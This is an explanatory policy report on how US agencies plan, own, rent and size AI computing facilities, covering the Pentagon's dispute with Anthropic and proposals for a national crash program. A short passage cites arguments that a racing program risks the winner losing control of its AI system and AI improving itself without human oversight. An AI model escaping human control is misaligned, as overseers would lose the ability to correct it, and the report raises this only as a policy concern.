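# How the US government plans and builds its own AI computing facilities

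## What government-run AI compute is and which agencies build it

Government-run AI compute is processing capacity for artificial intelligence that a public agency owns or controls. In the United States, the main builders are the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Energy has run some of the world's largest scientific computers for decades. All three now want facilities large enough to train or run the most capable AI models, but private companies own nearly all facilities of that size. People measure compute in chips when they buy it, in arithmetic operations when they use it, and in megawatts of electricity when they power it.

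### Training, inference and clusters

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, a program feeds text, images or other data through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer an analyst's question. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs, processors originally designed for computer graphics, suit this work because they can do thousands of multiplications at once. People often use "GPU" loosely for any AI accelerator chip, including those not designed for graphics, such as Google's TPU.

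A cluster is a group of GPUs that a network joins into one machine. In training, the network matters about as much as the chips. Each GPU works out corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and the GPUs must combine their corrections before the next step can begin. This repeats for weeks or months, and a single slow link leaves chips across the cluster idle. Owners therefore usually put a cluster in one building or on one campus, with very fast connections inside it. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) points out that some owners build clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work requires, so a chip count alone does not establish that an agency could train a large model.

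Inference is easier to spread across sites than training. A request needs one copy of the model, on a single GPU or a small group of them, and other copies can run in other states without exchanging any data. An agency that only wants to use models can therefore manage with several modest sites. The largest training runs are also becoming somewhat less tied to a single campus. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. But those campuses are huge, so this is not a way to train a frontier model on scattered small clusters.

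### How an AI cluster differs from a scientific supercomputer

The government already owns several of the fastest computers in the world by the usual ranking. It built them mainly to simulate physical systems such as the climate, fusion plasmas and the inside of a nuclear weapon. A simulation advances in tiny steps, and rounding errors carry over from one step to the next, so scientists use 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen significant digits. AI models work with much less precision. Developers train them with 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit numbers, and some inference uses 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, and a chip can process far more of them per second.

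The number format has a large effect on headline speeds. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) gives the speed of Lux, an AI machine now operating at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.) The 8-bit speed is about 63 times the 64-bit speed and the 4-bit speed is about 126 times it, so an exaflop figure in a press release means very little without the number format.

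The standard supercomputer ranking, the twice-yearly TOP500 list, uses a test called LINPACK, in which the computer solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports the November 2026 results: China's LineShine came first at 2.198 exaflops, and the Department of Energy's El Capitan second at 1.809. LineShine contains no accelerator chips, and switching to mixed precision makes it only 3.6 times faster, so first place on this list is weak evidence of strength in AI. The list also omits many competing systems because entry is voluntary and, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues explain in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies have little reason to take a cluster away from paying work to run the test.

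AI builders instead judge a machine by how long a training run of a given size will take and, for inference, by how many users it can serve, how quickly and at what cost. Training time depends on utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that a real run achieves (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assume 40% in their estimates). A scientific machine typically works through a queue of jobs from many research groups, while one large training run can occupy most of an AI cluster for months. Supercomputers with GPUs can train models, and AI clusters can run some simulations, but optimizing a machine for one use makes it less suited to the other.

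### The agencies and what they need compute for

The Department of Energy has two large computing programs with different purposes. Its Office of Science funds basic research in physics, chemistry, materials and related fields. Researchers funded by other agencies or companies can also use facilities at the office's laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists its goals for AI in science: finding and designing new materials, controlling fusion plasmas, and analyzing the enormous output of experiments and simulations while they run. Much of this work requires models trained on scientific data, and commercial developers have little reason to build them. The department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is meant to connect the supercomputers, laboratories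 and datasets into one platform for such work.

The other program belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and the NNSA has since relied heavily on simulation to judge whether aging warheads still work. It now wants AI to speed up that work and the engineering of components. The same strategy describes AI models for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons, and the department also considers these models critical for assessing the nuclear risks of companies' AI models. That assessment is hard to run on an outside cloud because a useful test involves classified knowledge of weapons.

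The Department of Defense is by far the largest federal buyer of AI. Brookings (2026) counted 1,319 AI contracts there in 2026, against 134 at the Department of Health and Human Services, which had the second most. The department and its services, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, use language models in systems such as Maven, which helps personnel choose battlefield targets. So far they use large models mostly for inference, on networks at several security levels. The Pentagon also asked for its own AI computing in its fiscal 2027 budget request.

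The intelligence agencies, among them the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA, which is also part of the Department of Defense), have more material than analysts can read. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes AI models as particularly valuable for finding communications intercepts that people overlooked. The agencies' classified networks never connect to the public internet, so they cannot send requests to a company's ordinary data center. In May 2026, the CIA and NSA therefore could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which required more Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips than the classified networks had.

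### Who owns and who runs a national laboratory

Most of the Energy Department's big computers are in its 17 national laboratories. The government owns the laboratory, including the land and the main equipment, and a contractor employs the staff and runs it under a management and operating contract. Officials call this model government-owned, contractor-operated. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) traces it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and still uses it with few exceptions. According to a list from NLDC (2021), the council of the laboratories' directors, Iowa State University runs Ames, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and a company called Triad National Security runs Los Alamos. The government itself operates only one of the laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

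The other sixteen are federally funded research and development centers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) defines their purpose as meeting an agency's special long-term research need that existing resources cannot meet as well. For AI, it matters at least as much that contractors operate the centers, which exempts them from many federal limits on pay and hiring, as the report's 2017 edition noted. A laboratory can therefore pay an engineer more than the civil service would, though still less than a leading AI company. Contractor operation also means that most of the people who run a government supercomputer at these laboratories are not government employees.

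### Four arrangements that news reports confuse

A headline about "government AI compute" may refer to any of four arrangements, which give the government very different degrees of control.

In the simplest arrangement, an agency owns the machine, as with El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The agency pays for the hardware and electricity, and it decides who may use the machine and for what. Commercial models can still run on government machines. Los Alamos, for example, ran OpenAI's o3 model on its own Venado supercomputer. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, cited this example in a letter urging Congress to secure more such capacity, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument.

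Companies can build private data centers on government land. In July 2025, the Department of Energy offered four of its sites to companies that would build data centers and power plants there, according to Lockwood's collection of notes on government and AI. The military can make a similar arrangement through an enhanced use lease, a long lease of military land to a private developer who pays in cash or in kind. The developer owns the chips and can sell their use to commercial customers. Unless the contract reserves some capacity for the agency, the data center may add nothing to the government's own computing capacity.

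Agencies can also rent computing from commercial cloud providers. The intelligence agencies and the military run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, in data centers that are physically separate from the public ones and follow stricter security rules. An agency that rents doesn't have to build anything, but it depends on the provider's schedule, because a company cannot quickly convert an ordinary data center to classified work. Even when they had the money, the agencies faced a long wait for new chips.

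Finally, public grants of computing time give researchers hours on machines that someone else owns, which widens access without adding to the government's own stock of machines. The Department of Energy allocates time on its largest computers this way. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives researchers and students computing time provided by companies and federal agencies. The government bought no GPUs for it, according to the personal site veda.ng, which cites a foundation estimate of about $100 million in private in-kind contributions over the first two years.

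A project can fit more than one of these categories. Lux is in a national laboratory, but The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that only about half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server working for one hour) will go to the Genesis Mission. The rest is available to AMD, the chipmaker partnering with the department on the project, so counting all of Lux as government capacity gives about double the correct figure.

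### From the largest machines to a small share

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge. It had about 28,000 GPUs, needed 13 megawatts of power and cost roughly $200 million. Scientists used it for research in many fields, and training large models was a minor part of its work. In the dataset of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, government machines, American and for a time Chinese, remained the most powerful through 2023. By then commercial products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot had convinced investors that large models could earn money, and those investors funded private clusters. By March 2025 the most powerful machine was Colossus, a cluster owned by the AI company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's computing power, needed about 300 megawatts and had hardware that cost an estimated $7 billion. El Capitan,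 the largest known public-sector machine, had 22% of Colossus's computing power.

The government kept building at its old pace, while the leading private machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year and the leading public ones 1.9 times. The most expensive government systems had cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus. An agency usually builds a few machines for research, while a large technology company builds dozens to serve its customers. Lockwood, who worked at an Energy Department computing center before joining Microsoft, says, "50 MW sounds big to the government, but it's not for industry." The gap has since widened. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, found that the record for a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and every holder of the record has been private. In November 2026, Epoch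 AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. El Capitan drew just under 30 megawatts in its LINPACK run.

The latest direct estimate of the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance is from 2025. In the dataset of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, that share fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Systems with mixed ownership make up the rest. The researchers ran automated web searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract system names from the results, added machines from the TOP500 and other lists, and checked each one by hand. They estimate that they found only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Governments publish more about their machines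 than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower than 15%. The US government's own share must be smaller still, because the figure covers the whole world and counts universities as public.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All other owners, including Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies, governments and universities, held the remaining 29%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases these figures on estimates of how many chips each vendor sold, rather than on known machines, and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them, so the classified cloud that Amazon runs for the intelligence agencies would count as Amazon's. Ownership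 figures therefore understate how much compute the government can use, but nobody outside the classified programs can say by how much.

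## Deciding whether the government needs its own frontier-scale compute

Advocates of a government AI facility usually argue that computing power largely decides which country leads in AI, and that the government must therefore own a good deal of it. The evidence that computing power largely decides leadership is fairly strong, though weaker than it looked in 2023. But it doesn't show that the government must own the compute, because the country would still lead if American companies held all of it. An agency needs another reason to own a facility, and most of the usual reasons justify either a contract or a machine well below frontier scale.

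### Why compute came to look decisive

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, measured how language models improve as they grow. A model in training predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The software podcast CoRecursive summarizes the result: loss falls as a power law in compute, data and the number of weights. For compute, researchers usually write such a law like this:

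L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOP), L∞ is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and researchers fit A and α to their measurements. Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 with L∞ set to zero, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11% and a hundred times cut it by about 21%. These gains were small for such enormous spending, but they were predictable, so a company could fund a large run with a fair idea of the loss it would reach.

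Training runs then grew very fast. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve its users. OpenAI instead gave GPT-5 less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.)

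The last part of the argument is that a rival can hire researchers and read papers but can't quickly copy the factories that make advanced chips. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only one Dutch company can build. If a model's loss depends on compute and compute depends on those chips, then whoever controls the chips can hold a lead. That reasoning supports export controls at least as directly as it supports a government data center.

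### What the 2026 evidence does to the argument

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability given to the correct token (a geometric mean) rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the later model.

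*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow instead. When compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. To make the curve seven times steeper through compute alone, a company whose training compute had been growing fourfold a year would have to increase it about 16,000-fold a year (four to the seventh power).

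A less dramatic explanation for the bend is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, it then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it already had. Pachocki similarly credits mostly long-term research and compute investment, with automation of research playing a smaller part. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and reports doubts about the chart, including the small amount of test data. The catch-up explanation seems the most likely. If it is right, compute is still important, but a company with plenty of chips made little progress in pretraining for two years.

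OpenAI's models did get much better in those two years, mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI (he is now Anthropic's chief science officer) and stressed that loss does not register this stage at all. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the comparison he drew for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

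| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, but it needs well-designed tasks and people who know how to grade them, which an agency doesn't get by buying GPUs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that gives models few attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted.

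According to IT之家, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed in 2025 had it followed the old trend. By You's ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 20,000 GPUs for a few months, fewer than the 28,000 much slower GPUs in Summit. A single training run is therefore more feasible for a national laboratory than the size of private campuses suggests. The companies' advantage lies more in the experiments that precede the run, reinforcement learning, and the models that help with the research.

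That help is now considerable. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that surveyed researchers at the company said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. A government team with the same chips but without those agents would work more slowly.

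China's results are the hardest test for the chip argument. For each open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago the best publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla measured the length of the tasks that models can complete and put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu trained its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, so a competitive model no longer requires Nvidia's chips.

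These figures probably understate the American lead, because American companies often haven't released their best models. Followers also have an easier job than leaders, since they can copy methods that others had to discover. Even so, a compute advantage that both parties in Washington consider large has given the US a lead of only a few months in published models. Compute is still necessary for leadership, and more of it helps, but it no longer seems to keep competitors out for years. A government cluster adds to the national lead only if companies would not otherwise have built the same capacity.

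### Where ownership is needed and where a contract would do

A contract can provide the separation that classified data needs, as it does for the intelligence agencies, whose classified cloud belongs to Amazon. Even so, classified data is the reason defense and intelligence officials most readily give for government ownership. The intelligence agencies needed to reserve capacity earlier, from any owner, to avoid their chip shortage of May 2026, and a government-owned facility with old chips would not have prevented it. Ownership makes more sense where an agency wants to train models on material so restricted that a cloud company could not clear enough staff, or where it will use the machine heavily for years and renting would cost more.

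No company sells assessments of aging warheads, so the National Nuclear Security Administration has good reason to own the machines it uses to make them. AI complicates this argument because a task with no commercial market can still run on ordinary hardware. A cluster that trains a chatbot can also train a model of new alloys. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, a 2024 response to a proposed Energy Department AI program, Lockwood urged the department to stop assuming that it needs 64-bit arithmetic and to ask what it could achieve with 16-bit numbers. He also noted that officials spoke of trillion-parameter models for science while citing papers about models with a few billion parameters, which researchers can train in a couple of hours. Work of that size needs a steady supply of GPUs, but far less than a frontier-scale cluster.

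For public science, the strongest evidence concerns research spending in general. *The Returns of Government R&D*, which Lockwood quotes, is an economic study of changes in federal research budgets. It credits government-funded research with about a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War. That strongly supports giving scientists more computing time, which an agency can do by buying machines, renting them or handing out credits. The argument for owning machines is that they secure access when supply is short. Microsoft's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company had turned away customers who wanted raw GPUs for training because demand for inference was so high. A university group will always lose that competition for chips. A public machine would protect the group's access, but so would a long contract that reserved a fixed number of chips.

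Testing commercial models independently takes far less compute than training them, since the tester only has to run a finished model and sometimes retrain it a little. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, fills about 1.56 terabytes, and published setups for running it range from eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs to 64 or more accelerators, as Tom's Hardware reports. A testing center running hundreds of copies at once would still be small by industry standards. It should probably control its own machines, because a test on the developer's computers depends on the developer's cooperation, and because nuclear tests involve classified questions. Hardware seldom limits testers, though. When METR examined Anthropic from the inside, Anthropic redacted some of the key findings from the public version of METR's report. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let it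 use the same private test data. A government tester most needs a legal right to access the models, including unreleased ones, and the data behind the developers' claims.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The remaining reason for an agency to have its own data center is that it would not have to depend on suppliers or accept their conditions. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows the extent to which this is true.

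The Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he demanded that Anthropic accept that language within three days. The company refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk, according to the appeals court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered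 Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government acted against Anthropic under two statutes, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in that case covers risks from "any person", while the one in the California case concerns adversaries. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit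 Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

The case isn't over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which includes his remarks, also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

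Government-owned chips would have changed little in this dispute. They prevent a supplier from switching off a model that is already running, but the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its Claude Gov models after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges relied instead on the facts that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and that the company had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. An agency running Claude on its own computers would have faced the same refusals and license terms.

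Joel Thayer of AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier deep inside military systems should have no "private veto over lawful operations". A buyer can reasonably insist on this principle, although the company was also entitled to decline the business. The buyer enforces it through contract terms and by having other models ready. It can sign with several developers. It can also run an American open-weight model such as Ergo, whose maker can't withdraw the weights, and accept being about six months behind the frontier. Government compute is useful in both cases, and a modest inference cluster is enough to let an agency switch models without waiting for a cloud company to approve or host the replacement.

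Full independence would require the government to train its own general model, and only this option needs a frontier-scale training facility. It also needs researchers, data and methods that are now almost entirely inside a few companies, and the model would fall behind within months unless the team kept training new ones. The government would still have to get its chips from Nvidia or another private supplier.

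### Objections to building, and the replies

Lockwood doubts that the government can keep up with industry. The Department of Energy asked for bids on its Frontier supercomputer in 2018, and the machine first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2022. Microsoft made a comparable jump in computing power in less than two years, while Oak Ridge needed four. xAI and Nvidia went from the first rack of an exascale machine to the first job in under three weeks. Lockwood attributes the difference to pressure from paying customers. A supercomputer that arrives a year late delays some papers, but in industry a few months can decide who makes a fortune. He expects talented staff to keep leaving for industry, a problem made worse by unstable budgets, and suggests that laboratories plan for constant turnover, as they already do with postdoctoral researchers.

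He works in the industry that he praises, but the dates are a matter of record. Part of the best reply to his argument is his own view that the department has chosen to spend years on reviews and on reducing technical risk, and could choose otherwise. It could order a standard commercial design instead of helping to develop a new one. He also sees a role for the government in AI for science and in safety and security, where companies have less reason to invest. His argument is therefore much stronger against building a government rival to OpenAI than against building a machine for the government's own work.

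Delay is especially harmful because AI hardware becomes outdated so quickly. If the record for the largest AI data center keeps doubling every seven months, a machine that matched the record when it was ordered would be at about 9% of the record if it arrived two years later, and less than 1% if it arrived after four. An agency can limit this loss by treating the site, power supply and cooling as the long-lived investment, replacing the chips every few years, and moving older chips to inference and scientific work. Renting shifts the risk to the provider, which will charge for it. None of this helps an agency whose stated aim is to stay at the frontier, since it would have to find money for new chips again and again.

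Government purchases also leave fewer chips for other buyers. In 2024 Nvidia reported that four customers accounted for almost half of its quarterly revenue, and Lockwood notes that each bought on a scale beyond the Energy Department's two computing programs. If the department bought at its usual scale, the effect on American companies would be slight. At frontier scale, in a year when supply is fixed, the government would mostly get chips that other American buyers would have bought, so the country would have no more compute overall. Total capacity would grow only if the public project added something that was missing, such as new power plants or land that companies couldn't otherwise use.

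### Proposals for a national crash program

Some people want the government to do much more than fill gaps. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) the leading recommendation of its annual report. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. The commission's plan remains a proposal, and it resembles the original Manhattan Project less than its name suggests. The commission asked Congress for long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a high priority rating that would put AI orders ahead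 of others, but not for a government-owned laboratory.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a US crash program funded at the Apollo program's peak share of national income, about 0.8% or some $240 billion a year, could buy the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. Used together, they could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 and would need roughly 7.4 gigawatts. That run would be at least 2,000 times larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the power is about seven times what the computing hardware at the largest site drew in November 2026. The estimate assumes chip purchases so large that they would almost certainly cut into the companies' own orders. It is also weak evidence of how capable the resulting model would be, since OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 suggests that a larger training run can disappoint without better training methods.

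Critics object to the goal as well as the cost. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would notice such a project and respond before it succeeded, perhaps by sabotaging the facility or starting its own program. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a related point in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that if AI would give one country overwhelming military power, racing for it increases the risk of war and the risk that the winner loses control of the system. Supporters answer that China may race whatever the United States does, and that a government project could guard its weights better than a startup can. Both sides are guessing about Chinese intentions, but the claim that China would notice the project is firmer, because nobody could hide a project that uses seven gigawatts of power.

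A crash program would also conflict with proposals now coming from the companies. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan prefers other measurements, but he agrees that the industry must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. A national program built to race would have a strong incentive to ignore such limits.

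Another concern is who would control the result. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 that merging Western AI projects into one would concentrate power dangerously. Defenders of a public program can fairly reply that power is already concentrated, with five companies owning most of the world's AI compute, and that Congress and the courts can at least supervise a public agency. Secrecy would weaken that supervision. In the Anthropic dispute, the company's refusal slowed the Pentagon down, which Thayer regards as the problem and others regard as a safeguard. With a state-owned model, no company would have a say in the decision.

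The comparison to the Manhattan Project is also weak. In 1942 no private industry was making atomic bombs, so the government had to create one. Today private AI companies are already building the largest computing sites, and supporters of a crash program would have to show what it would add to that work.

### A test for a proposed facility

An official reviewing a proposal can ask these questions in order and stop once an answer settles the decision.

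1. What will the machine do in its first year, and for whom? "AI leadership" is not an answer, because private compute serves that purpose too. If a company already sells the result, buy the result.
2. Which model will it run, and under whose terms? If the plan depends on a commercial model, sign the license, including the permitted uses and the supply of updates, before ordering chips. Name a second model that could replace it.
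3. Does the work require training a frontier model? Inference, testing and most scientific models do not. If so, plan a smaller machine.
4. Could a contract give the same control? It would have to reserve a fixed number of current chips, meet the security rules, and guarantee priority in a crisis. If a provider will sign that at a reasonable price, rent.
5. Would the machine still be worth having if it arrived two years late, and is there money to replace its chips? If either answer is no, don't build a machine whose value depends on being at the frontier.

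A proposal that passes all five questions has a real case for government ownership. A machine for weapons work can pass without being frontier-scale. A proposal for a general model to rival those of OpenAI or Anthropic will usually fail the fifth question, and often the second, because nobody has said who will train it.

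## Working out the size: chips, power and cost of a training facility

An agency that decides to build should start from the model it wants to train and calculate how many arithmetic operations the training requires, then how many chips, how much power and how much money. Announcements tend to start with a round number of GPUs instead. The calculation uses three short formulas. Its result can easily be off by a factor of two, but that is accurate enough to catch a proposal that is ten times too large or too small for its purpose.

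### From the model to the number of chips

The size of the model and the amount of data determine how many operations a training run needs:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model performs two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more per weight. The formula holds for a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For those, a planner counts only the weights that each token uses. Meta's Llama 3.1 is dense and has 405 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

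The number of operations a machine can supply is:

training operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Suppose an agency has 100,000 B200 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The agency gets 35% utilization and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

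A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, the run could train a dense model with 2.4 trillion weights on 48 trillion tokens.

The government's stated plans call for smaller models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, promises a way to train science models with several hundred billion to a trillion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, training a dense model with a trillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 18 days on the example machine. 18,000 GPUs could train it in 100 days. A proposal for 100,000 GPUs therefore needs another justification, such as many models at once, a lot of inference, or a much larger model.

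### Checking the speed, the utilization and the days

A planner can easily get the peak speed wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic for a board of eight GPUs, or 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second each, which is double the figure in the example. A footnote to Nvidia's specifications for a related product explains that its figures for this kind of arithmetic assume sparsity unless otherwise noted. With sparsity, half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. Ordinary training does not produce that pattern, so a planner should halve the number. For the GB200, a version of the chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives a speed without sparsity of 2.5 × 10^15, close to the halved figure. The same page gives 5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, so a team that can train in 8-bit could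 approach twice the operations from the same machine, though some steps still need more precision.

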